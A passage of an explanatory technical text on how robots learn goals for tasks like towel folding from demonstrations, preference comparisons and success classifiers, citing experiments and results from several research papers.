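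Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road types and turns. On trips outside the training data, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% when predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing inverse method. The approach spread despite this small improvement. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a later version the most popular formulation of the problem at the time.

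### Plates and almonds

A road map shows in advance where each turn leads, but a robot arm has no such map of what its movements will do to a plate. It also can't calculate Z by listing every possible attempt. In each round of the basic procedure, the algorithm finds the policy that the current reward favours, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward. This becomes impractical if finding each policy takes hours of practice on a real robot.

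*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) made it practical to learn a reward from demonstrations by alternating between updating the reward and improving the policy. The robot makes a few attempts, and the algorithm uses them to update the reward so that the demonstrations score higher relative to the robot's own attempts. The policy then improves slightly under the new reward, and the cycle repeats. (The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.)

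The algorithm also uses the robot's attempts to estimate Z. High-reward attempts contribute most to that sum, and the policy produces more of them as it improves. The algorithm corrects for this uneven sampling by giving less weight to attempts that the policy was especially likely to produce.

The cost function was a neural network, which can represent many more goals than a weighted sum of chosen features. To constrain it, Finn and colleagues penalised costs that changed abruptly over time or failed to fall steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty assumes that the demonstrator is always getting closer to the goal. That is reasonable for putting a plate in a rack, but not when someone undoes a bad fold and starts again.

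They tested the method on a PR2, the type of robot that Abbeel's group had earlier programmed to fold towels. The robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack and, in a separate task, pour almonds from one cup into another. A person taught both tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand. The appendix gives 20 demonstrations for the plate and 30 for the almonds, but the main text gives 25 to 30 for both.

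| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Relative entropy IRL is an earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't adapt its sampling to the current cost. A plate trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. For pouring, 84.7% is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, not the share of pours that succeeded. A simpler cost function without a neural network scored 0% on pouring.

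The plate task shows how hard it can be to write down a goal. The researchers' hand-written cost function made the arm move too aggressively, and it cracked a plate. But the learned cost function took the gripper's position relative to the correct slot as an input, so the researchers had already specified where the plate should go. The robot mainly had to learn how to get it there gently.

The pouring results are less encouraging about reusing a learned goal. When Finn and colleagues used the learned cost function to train a new policy from scratch, the share of almonds in the cup fell to 34%. The cost function described good pouring only near the movements the robot had been practising, and they suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function. They also compared their method with another inverse method, so the results don't show whether inferring a cost function works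 better than copying the demonstrations.

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, but they found the problem too underdetermined for this to work. That failure is more relevant to folding than either success, because a towel's shape can't be described by a short list of coordinates instead of pixels.

### The towels that are always folded in thirds

Suppose an operator folds every towel in thirds. They may do it because the linen cupboard has narrow shelves that only fit towels folded this way, because they like how it looks, or because they learned it as a child and have never thought about it since. The recordings would be the same in all three cases, so even a thousand more would not help the robot work out which reason is the right one.

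Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner can narrow the reward down only to the set of rewards that have the same best actions as the true one, including every reward that differs from it by potential-based shaping.

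An imperfect demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. Someone who folds in halves one time in ten gives some indication of how much they prefer thirds, whereas someone who never does could have a strong preference or a slight one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner knows how the frequency of mistakes depends on how bad they are, only two kinds of ambiguity about the reward remain: potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave its average unchanged.

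For example, suppose that tugging at a corner frees it half the time and snags the hem the other half. A reward of 1 for freeing the corner and 0 for snagging the hem averages 0.5. Swapping the two values gives the same average, so the demonstrator would behave the same way under both rewards.

This is often harmless. If the robot will fold the same towels in the same laundry, any reward that makes the right actions score highest will do, and the reason for folding in thirds doesn't matter. It becomes a problem when conditions change. With a looser fabric that snags nine times in ten, the first reward for tugging averages 0.1 and the second averages 0.9, so a robot trained on the second would tend to tug. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general: wherever actions have different consequences in the new setting, the demonstrations place essentially no limit on the values the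 learned reward can give them. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome. A sensible algorithm would also be unlikely to choose a reward for snagged hems, but that would be due to its built-in assumptions, since the demonstrations can't rule that reward out.

The operator's habit is a different kind of problem. All these methods need a model of how people's goals produce their behaviour, and in the usual model, people do what is best for their goals, apart from random mistakes. Folding in thirds out of habit doesn't fit that model, so the algorithm treats the habit as part of the goal. The same happens with clumsiness. Nearly everyone folds slowly through a remote controller, and slowness that appears in every recording doesn't look like a random mistake. An algorithm could easily infer a reward that favours slow folds, like the one with a bonus of 0.22 per second.

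Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors, because building a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. They also review attempts to learn such a model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that learning a person's goal and errors together from the same recordings always allows degenerate solutions if the algorithm just selects the simplest combined explanation. For example, someone who wants towels folded in thirds and folds them competently produces the same towels as someone who hates thirds and always folds them wrong.

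These results concern learning what people want in general. Skalse and Abate allow that ambiguity and modelling errors might be avoidable in very narrow domains, and folding towels is a very narrow task. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of the person reduced the errors in the inferred reward. For a robot, that model may not need to include much psychology, because an engineer could build in the assumption that slowness at the controller isn't deliberate.

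### Narrowing the possibilities

A robot can reduce the ambiguity by watching the same person in different circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a learner can recover the reward from demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or from demonstrations by people who discount the future at two different rates. The result assumes that the demonstrator's choices are random in a particular way. In the towel example, the robot could watch the operator fill a cupboard with wide shelves. If the operator switched to folding in halves, that would suggest the narrow shelves had been the reason for thirds. If the operator still folded in thirds, the robot could rule out the shelves but would not know whether the cause was preference or habit.

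Designers can also build in assumptions about which goals are plausible. Finn and colleagues describe earlier robots whose designers supplied detailed features. For one robot that learned table tennis, these included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. Such features rule out many strange rewards, but choosing them takes much of the same knowledge as writing the reward by hand.

A robot can also act without deciding which goal is right. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), a group at MIT applied this idea to setting a dinner table. A robot that only ever sees people put out the dishes before the cutlery can't tell whether the order is a social convention or a coincidence. The researchers wrote each possible goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this must eventually happen" or "this must not happen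 until that has". The robot assigned a probability to each formula and took all of them into account when planning.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to the rule that dishes must come first and 0.7 to the rule that the order doesn't matter. Shah and colleagues describe four ways of acting on such a belief:

- **Most likely:** the robot follows only the most probable formula. Here, any order is fine.
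- **Maximum coverage:** it satisfies as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities. Putting the dishes first satisfies both.
- **Minimum regret:** it gains each formula's probability when it satisfies the formula and loses that amount when it doesn't. Dishes first scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, and cutlery first scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- **Chance constrained:** it drops the least likely formulas, as long as the chance of having dropped the right one stays below a chosen limit, and then scores the rest in the same way as minimum regret.

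They consider minimum regret the natural choice for goals inferred from demonstrations. A robot using it puts the dishes first even though it assigns that rule a low probability of being real, because following the rule has no downside.

According to MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, a robot watched 30 demonstrations of setting a table with eight objects and assigned probabilities to 25 formulas describing possible goals. It then made six mistakes in 20,000 simulated attempts and none in several attempts with a real arm. When the researchers hid a fork, the robot set the rest of the table and added the fork once it appeared.

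These numbers are impressive, but the task suits the method. The system receives a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the fork is in place, and the researchers wrote the templates for the formulas. Folding a towel fits this format less well because neatness is a matter of degree. Hedging is also easy only when some action satisfies every plausible goal. A robot that is unsure whether thirds are required can safely fold a thin towel in thirds. If a thick bath towel comes out lumpy in thirds and flat in halves, the robot has to risk getting either the number of folds or the flatness wrong.

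### Copying the movements instead

Behaviour cloning avoids the question of goals altogether. Engineers adjust the policy so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible given the observations that came before them:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here oₜ is what the robot observed at step t of a recording, and aₜ is what the operator did. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs. The robot learns to copy what the operator does, such as always folding in thirds, without having to practise during training and without a model of the operator's intentions.

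The main weakness of copying people is distribution shift. One small error can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make more errors. Dean Pomerleau noticed the problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network he trained to steer a van by copying a human driver.

A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose an attempt has T steps, and the robot has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while its situation still resembles the demonstrations. In the worst case, a mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

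$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

This bound grows with the square of the task's length, because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps for each mistake to ruin. At ten movements a second, a one-minute fold has 600 steps. If the robot makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps, the bound is about 18 spoiled steps per attempt. For a two-minute fold, it is about 72. A robot that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.06 spoiled steps in the one-minute fold and 0.12 in the two-minute fold.

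The average of 18 comes from a few very bad attempts. About 94% of the one-minute folds contain no mistakes, and the rest lose about half their steps. Real robots fall between the two extremes, since a slightly crooked towel may not affect the next movement much, but a towel on the floor ends the attempt.

The remedy is to show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. In DAgger, published by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, the robot runs its current policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain the policy on the old and new examples together. If the expert can limit the damage from a mistake, the error bound grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. People find it awkward to specify the correct joint movement for an arm they aren't controlling, so operators of real robots more often take over when something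 goes wrong and steer the arm out of trouble. The recording becomes new training data.

Corrections don't solve the problem of poor operators. The training objective rewards the policy for reproducing whatever the operator did, including pauses and fumbled grasps. Engineers can discard bad recordings or give more weight to the better parts, for instance by using a model to score how much progress each part made. But then they need a standard for what counts as better, which is part of the problem cloning was supposed to avoid.

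### What robots that fold cloth use now

In 2026, cloth-folding robots usually started by copying demonstrations, but copying was seldom enough by itself. Recordings of corrections and recoveries helped in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' T-shirt robot succeeded 43.0% of the time after copying later data that included corrections, nearly triple the rate for plain cloning. But the second policy also had more data, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

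Recent folding systems make little use of inverse reinforcement learning, though it is still an active research subject. They have relied more on written rules, judgements of success and comparisons between attempts, probably for practical reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning has to keep finding new policies as its estimate of the reward changes, which is slow on real cloth. Finn and colleagues' trouble with raw images also suggests that demonstrations leave too many possible goals open. A person can label a folded shirt as a success or a failure in a few seconds, so the robot has less need to guess from demonstrations what counts as success.

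## Can people teach the goal by saying which of two attempts is better?

Comparing two attempts can show which is better even when both succeed. But each comparison provides very little information, so engineers need a way to turn hundreds of them into a reward.

### From choices to scores

Most of this work uses the **Bradley–Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every attempt a score r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

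$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r(A)-r(B))\right)}$$

| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that the person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning, with only two attempts to choose from. In the earlier towel example, the demonstrator flattened the towel first nine times in ten, which gave a gap of about 2.2 points between the two attempts. The formula gives the same gap when someone picks the flattened towel in nine comparisons out of ten.

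Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 points to every score would not change the predictions. The scores therefore rank the attempts without showing whether even the best one is good enough. The model also assumes a consistent ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Suppose someone prefers A to B because it has fewer wrinkles, B to C because its edges line up, and C to A because the robot was faster. No set of scores fits all three answers, and the best fit gives all three attempts the same score.

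To score attempts that nobody has compared, engineers train a neural network to produce r from the robot's recordings. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips, and treated a clip's score as the sum of the rewards that the network gave to its steps. For each answer, the network incurs a loss:

$$L = -\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the network scores the two clips equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the preferred clip is 3 points ahead and rises to 3.05 if it is 3 points behind. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Each comparison pushes on the difference between the two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability the network gave the person's answer, which is 0.05 for a confident correct prediction and 0.95 for a confident wrong one. A wrong click on an obvious pair therefore distorts training more than a guess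 on a close pair.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual procedure as a cycle. The robot collects attempts with its current policy, a person compares some of them, engineers refit the reward model, and the policy trains on the new reward. The cycle repeats because a better policy reaches situations that the earlier comparisons didn't cover. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of crumpled towels has no basis for ranking two nearly perfect folds.

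### Choosing the next pair

If the program picks pairs at random, people will spend much of their time on comparisons whose answers the reward model already predicts. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models on the same answers and asked about the pairs on which their predictions varied most. Choosing questions this way is called **active learning**. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), the ideal question would maximise the expected information gain, which for a set of equally credible reward models is

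$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to A being preferred, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, and H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. With two models, four pairs of towels might look like this:

| Model 1's probability for A | Model 2's probability for A | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
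| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

In the first row, nobody can predict the answer, but it would not help decide between the models. In the last row, the answer would largely settle which model is right. Measuring how much the predictions vary is an approximation that takes less computation. It ranks these four pairs correctly, but it rates predictions of 99% and 59% as no more useful than 70% and 30%, although an answer would yield 0.21 bits in the first case.

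These calculations depend on the models' estimate of how reliably a person will answer. Reward models may disagree strongly about two attempts that are bad in different ways, and people also find such pairs hard to judge. The program can then keep asking questions that look informative but get nearly random answers.

### Early robots

Robots learned from human judgement before comparisons became the standard method. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Christian Daniel and colleagues had no reliable automatic measure of a good grasp, so they asked a person to rate a robot's grasps with numbers. Their algorithm chose which grasps the person rated. Around the same time, Ashesh Jain and colleagues let users correct the path that a robot arm proposed. The new path only had to be slightly better than the old one, and each correction served as a comparison between the two.

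In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made comparisons practical for neural networks. They didn't assume that anyone could reset the robot to a chosen state, so the two clips in a pair usually started from different situations. This is realistic for cloth, since nobody can recreate a heap of it exactly, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. A clip that starts with a nearly flat towel may look better even if the robot made less progress.

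Later researchers asked people fewer questions by treating every human demonstration as better than every robot attempt, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). This is risky for folding, because operators are often clumsy with a remote controller.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

People struggled to choose between a hygienic attempt that dropped the toast and an unhygienic one that didn't. Freeform Preference Learning, a method Torne and colleagues developed at Stanford, avoids this by asking about one criterion at a time. Annotators watch two full recordings side by side. For each criterion, such as speed or smoothness, they say which attempt is better or that the two are equal. Since they watch each pair once and answer several questions, each answer takes a little over half as long as an overall judgement. For the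 toast task, annotators gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs.

A single reward model handles all the criteria. It is based on a vision-language model, which is a model trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures. It receives images from the recording and the name of a criterion, and returns a score for that criterion. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss added up over the criteria:

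$$L = -\sum_{k} \log P(\text{preferred}_k \succ \text{rejected}_k \mid l_k)$$

Here lₖ is the name of criterion k in words, so the model can apply what it learns about "speed" when an annotator writes "fast".

The robot could then have maximised a weighted sum of the scores, but someone would have had to choose the weights. Torne and colleagues kept the scores separate instead:

1. The reward model scores every recorded attempt on every criterion in a chosen list.
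2. The program rescales the scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.
3. It adds the scores to the written instruction, so that an attempt at folding shorts might carry a 2.1 for the wrinkles in the first fold and a 1.2 for speed.
4. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt, given its images and scores.
5. When the robot works, the engineers ask for high scores, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high scores in the recordings.

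The policy can therefore learn from bad attempts without copying them when it matters. The robot then makes new attempts, people compare those, and training starts again.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real one-armed robot, running each method 20 times per task. They also trained reward models on single overall preferences. One version used the same number of pairs as their own method, and another used roughly the same number of answers.

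| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into the requested bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning plus the robot's successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
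| Freeform Preference Learning | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The method's average is 38 points higher than the next best. Part of that lead comes from the cube task, which tests whether a user can steer the robot to one of three bowls. The rival policies couldn't be steered, so they chose the right bowl at about the rate expected by chance. Without this task, the lead is still 33 points. The result for shorts is less certain. The difference between 55% and 30% is 11 successes versus six in 20 attempts, which could be due to chance. The shorts also started flat on the table, which is much easier than pulling them out of a heap.

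In the first of two simulated environments, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. In the second, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although the only fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The researchers then had the same policies use the left-hand peg instead. The peg columns show throughput, which is roughly the number of successes per 300 simulated steps.

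| Method | Bread and can, success | Right peg, throughput | Left peg, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Cloning plus successful attempts | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Weighted regression | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning | 17% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall preferences, same pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall preferences, same number of answers | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
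| Freeform Preference Learning | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The researchers tested advantage conditioning, a version of a method called RECAP, only in simulation. Weighted regression used the same reward model as Freeform Preference Learning, but it averaged the scores and gave better attempts more weight in cloning. It reached only 18% on the task with the bread and can, while overall preferences reached 79% when the policy received the scores as part of its input. Giving the policy the scores therefore mattered far more in that task than splitting them by criterion, and the remaining 5-point difference is within the margin of error.

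Separate criteria mattered more for the pegs. When the researchers asked for both speed and the right-hand peg, the robot finished in 253 steps on average, faster than any right-peg demonstration. Separate criteria also mattered on the real robot, where overall preferences did no better on average than cloning with the successful attempts added.

It is less clear how much annotators gain from naming their own criteria. The 41 labels for the toast task fell into six topics, and the policy used only five criteria: speed, smoothness, hygiene, plating quality and damage to the toast. Torne and colleagues also attribute the shift towards wrinkles and alignment in folding shorts to annotators' freedom to write their own criteria, but their appendix lists the criteria for shorts as fixed in advance. If the appendix is right, the shift only shows which of the supplied criteria the annotators used.

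The researchers acknowledge that people's time is expensive, that someone must choose which scores to ask for, and that the policy works with a fixed list of criteria even though the reward model accepts any wording. They also implemented the rival methods themselves, so their own method's lead depends partly on how well they tuned the others.

### Three ways to fold a pair of trousers

Engineers can also train a policy on preferences without a reward model. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tested this in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* on trousers, T-shirts and sleeves, with three folding styles for each. For each style, the policy received 60 demonstrations of that style as preferred examples and 60 of another style as rejected ones, without anyone comparing pairs of attempts. It started from a reference policy trained on 100 demonstrations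 of the remaining style.

A diffusion policy learns by predicting the random noise added to recorded movements, and it produces a movement by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Preference training pushes the policy to predict the noise more accurately than a reference policy does on preferred movements, and less accurately on rejected ones. The researchers compared four versions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of examples, and relative preference optimisation (RPO) gives more weight to pairs that look alike. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each example. The researchers' own version, RKO, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting.

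They scored each fold out of one point, with a share for each correct pick and each correct placement. A pick counted only if the robot lifted the cloth. The robot could recover from a mistake without a penalty. Each policy attempted each of the nine combinations of garment and style ten times.

| Method | Average score | Combinations in which it beat the plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.56 | n/a |
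| DPO | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Only RKO beat the plain policy every time in Moletta and colleagues' results, although they write that preference methods consistently did so. Scores varied widely between attempts. In a statistical test that counted a score of at least 0.75 as a success, they estimated an 87% probability that RKO is better than the plain policy for trousers and a 70% probability for sleeves. The plain policy started from a model trained on a separate folding task, but it didn't learn from the 60 rejected demonstrations, so RKO's advantage may come partly from those extra recordings. The researchers consider the use of these recordings a strength, since a laundry with recordings of other styles could reuse them.

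The scores measure whether the robot followed the right sequence, not whether the result was neat, so a garment with a crease across the front could still receive the full point.

### Rating a peel instead of comparing two

Comparisons aren't always necessary. In the peeling experiments, Lin and colleagues converted their expert's thickness labels and overall marks to numbers and trained the reward model to predict them directly. On attempts it hadn't seen, the model ranked pairs in the same order as the expert's labels more than 90% of the time.

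They then kept the original policy fixed and trained a small network to add corrections to its movements. The network learned from the existing demonstrations, giving more weight to movements with higher rewards. Each result below comes from five trials, and a peel counted as a success if its overall mark was above 3.

| Training | Apple: success | Apple: average mark | Potato: success | Potato: average mark |
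|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Corrections from thickness alone | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Corrections from overall marks alone | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Corrections from both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

With five trials, an increase from three successes to five could easily be luck, and Lin and colleagues advise caution about such gaps. The rise in marks is more convincing, especially for apples. Training with either part of the reward alone gave lower success rates than the original policy, so a robot trained on only part of what the expert cares about may do worse than one with no learned reward.

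Comparisons are more useful than ratings when annotators would disagree about what counts as a 6, or when one annotator's standards drift over several hours.

### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model can make the comparisons in place of a person. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave such a model two images from a simulated robot's attempts and a sentence describing the goal. The model analyzed in writing how well each image met the goal, then chose one or reported no clear difference. The program discarded the undecided pairs and fitted a reward function to the rest using the Bradley–Terry model.

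The researchers tried this on seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth diagonally. As a benchmark, they also trained robots on comparisons labeled using each simulator's own reward function. The vision-language model's labels worked as well or better on every task except cloth folding. Gemini-Pro, which they used for the other tasks, did poorly on the cloth, so they switched to GPT-4V, but the resulting policy still fell short of the benchmark. Both models are now old, and a newer one might do better.

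Asking the model to choose between images worked better than asking it to score each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer-opening task, most of the scores were probably zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero throughout. But the choices were less accurate when the two images showed similar progress. This is a serious limitation for folding, because more of a robot's attempts look alike as it improves, and the remaining differences are the small wrinkles and crooked edges that determine neatness.

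Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, used the same technique on a real robot that pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm. They found that the model's answers could be noisy and inconsistent in ambiguous scenes, so they added a second source of comparisons that ranked later images in an attempt above earlier ones. That ranking is usually right when dressing goes well but wrong when the sleeve snags. They trained three reward models on 8,000 comparisons each and tested the resulting policies on three people.

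| Source of comparisons | Upper arm covered | Whole arm covered |
|---|---|---|
| Time order only | 61% | 77% |
| Vision-language model only | 66% | 84% |
| Half from each | 73% | 87% |

The combination did best, though each figure comes from only nine trials. Combining the two sources probably helped because they fail in different situations.

### The force that a picture doesn't show

An image shows how far up the arm the sleeve has gone, but not how hard the robot is pulling. Even human judges can misread contact in a video, and in one well-known case they approved of a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp its object. Hao and colleagues therefore added a hand-written penalty for force to the learned reward:

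$$r = r_{\text{learned}} - 0.1\,\min\left(1,\; \frac{f}{8}\right)^2$$

Here f is the force in newtons. The penalty is 0.025 points for a pull of 4 N and 0.1 points for a pull of 8 N, and it stays at 0.1 for stronger pulls. Only about 5% of the forces in the training data were above 8 N, and during tests the robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 N.

A sensor measures force directly, so this term is much easier to write than one for wrinkles, but the engineers still had to choose its weight.

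In the main study, the robot dressed 12 people while they moved their arms. Over 168 trials, it covered 85% of the arm on average. It did worst when people lowered their arms, covering 40% of the upper arm, perhaps because the garment then hid the arm from the camera. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process was comfortable, and they rated the robot higher on both than two earlier methods. The experiments don't show how much of this is due to the penalty, because the new policy also received force readings as input and the researchers didn't test it without the penalty.

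The participants' opinions about comfort served only to evaluate the robot. Its reward came from a vision-language model, the order of the images and the engineers' formula, so the people wearing the sleeve had no say in the goal it learned.

### When households fold differently

Suppose a company collects comparisons of folded towels from many homes, and 60% of the answers come from people who always prefer towels folded in thirds and 40% from people who always prefer halves. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers by scoring thirds log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points higher. A robot that maximises this score folds every towel in thirds, which is wrong for the people who gave the other 40% of the answers. The scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose thirds six times in ten, so the company can't tell from them that the households disagree.

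Training a separate reward model for each home would solve this, but each family would have to answer hundreds of questions. Moletta and colleagues' approach needs 60 demonstrations of each style. At about 25 seconds each, someone would have to record 25 minutes of folding through a virtual-reality controller. A manufacturer could record a few common styles and let customers choose, but this wouldn't help a household whose style isn't included.

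Freeform Preference Learning is more flexible because a user can change the requested scores without retraining the robot. If "folded in thirds" is a criterion, one household can ask for a high score on it and another for a low one. In the cube task, a simple version of this, the robot used the requested bowl 81% of the time. However, the recordings must include attempts that score high and low on the criterion, and somebody has to decide what the criterion means. In the table-setting task, the most formal arrangement had the small plate to the left of the main one. A family with a different idea of a formal table would get the wrong setting no matter how high a score they requested.

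Lin and colleagues leave open how to adapt their reward to other users or model disagreement between annotators. These questions matter less in a commercial laundry, where a hotel can specify one fold for all its towels and a single trained annotator can apply that standard. In a home, two people may want different folds, and a robot that learns from both needs a rule for whose answer counts.

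## Can a robot judge from its cameras whether it is finished or getting closer?

A robot that practises all day makes far more attempts than anyone wants to watch and compare, so engineers train models to score its camera images automatically. The simplest models predict only whether the task is finished, and others estimate how much progress the robot has made.

### Learning what finished work looks like

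To build a success classifier for towels, an engineer collects images of folded towels, labelled 1, and of towels that aren't folded yet, labelled 0. A neural network then learns to turn an image s into a probability p(s) that the task is finished. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the images, where y is the label:

$$L = -\,y\log p(s) - (1-y)\log(1-p(s))$$

In training, an image of a folded towel adds 0.1 to the classifier's loss if the classifier gives a 90% probability that the towel is folded, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. Once the classifier works, the robot can use log p(s) as its reward, where p(s) is that probability. The reward is −4.6 at a probability of 1%, −2.3 at 10% and −0.1 at 90%, so it rises when the robot makes the towel look slightly more finished, even if the towel is still far from folded.

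Unfinished towels are the harder examples to collect, because a towel can be unfinished in so many ways. A robot in training will eventually produce a scene unlike any of the examples. If the classifier mistakes that scene for a folded towel, the robot learns to produce it again.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, addressed this problem on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. They supplied 80 images of finished work for each task and got the other labels during practice, in two ways. First, they labeled every image from the robot's practice as unfinished. Most of these labels were right, because a robot that is still learning seldom succeeds. Second, at regular intervals they had a person check the image that the classifier had scored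 highest since the last check. If the task was finished, they added the image to the finished examples.

In active learning, a person usually labels the images the model is least certain about. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. The robot seeks out whatever scores highly, so a wrongly high score does more damage than an uncertain one.

| Task | Questions to a person | Practice | Classifier trained once, in advance | Practice images only | Questions only | Both |
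|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 10 trials. The cloth had to hang smoothly, without wrinkles, and the robot learned this even without any questions. When the researchers used a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to a target position, the robot moved the gripper straight there and failed to drape the cloth. In the book task, a classifier can also accept a book in any empty slot, whereas a single photograph of the goal would specify one slot. But the robot began the cloth task with the cloth already in its gripper above the box, so it did not have to do the hard part of handling a heap.

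Seven years later, people still make many of these judgments. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots learning by trial and error in the real world typically get their rewards from people who label each attempt, or from hand-written functions that engineers tune at length. Yang and colleagues' T-shirt robot relied on labels from people. *OHP-RL* used an image classifier, but only for tasks much shorter than a fold.

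### One verdict for several minutes of work

A three-minute fold recorded at 30 frames a second produces 5,400 images, but the only useful information a success classifier adds is whether the fold succeeded at the end. As with a hand-written reward for the finished task, the robot still has to learn which movements helped, and this may take more attempts than a real robot can make.

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring a two-armed robot's practice at folding shorts. Before practising, the robot folded crumpled shorts in 4 of 12 tests. After three rounds of practice in which a person recorded only success or failure, it managed 2 of 12. A drop of two could easily be luck, but the same robot reached 8 of 12 when it practised with a score for progress instead. The researchers attribute the poor result to the flattening step. It takes about three minutes, which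 they say is too long to tell good movements from bad ones using only the result at the end.

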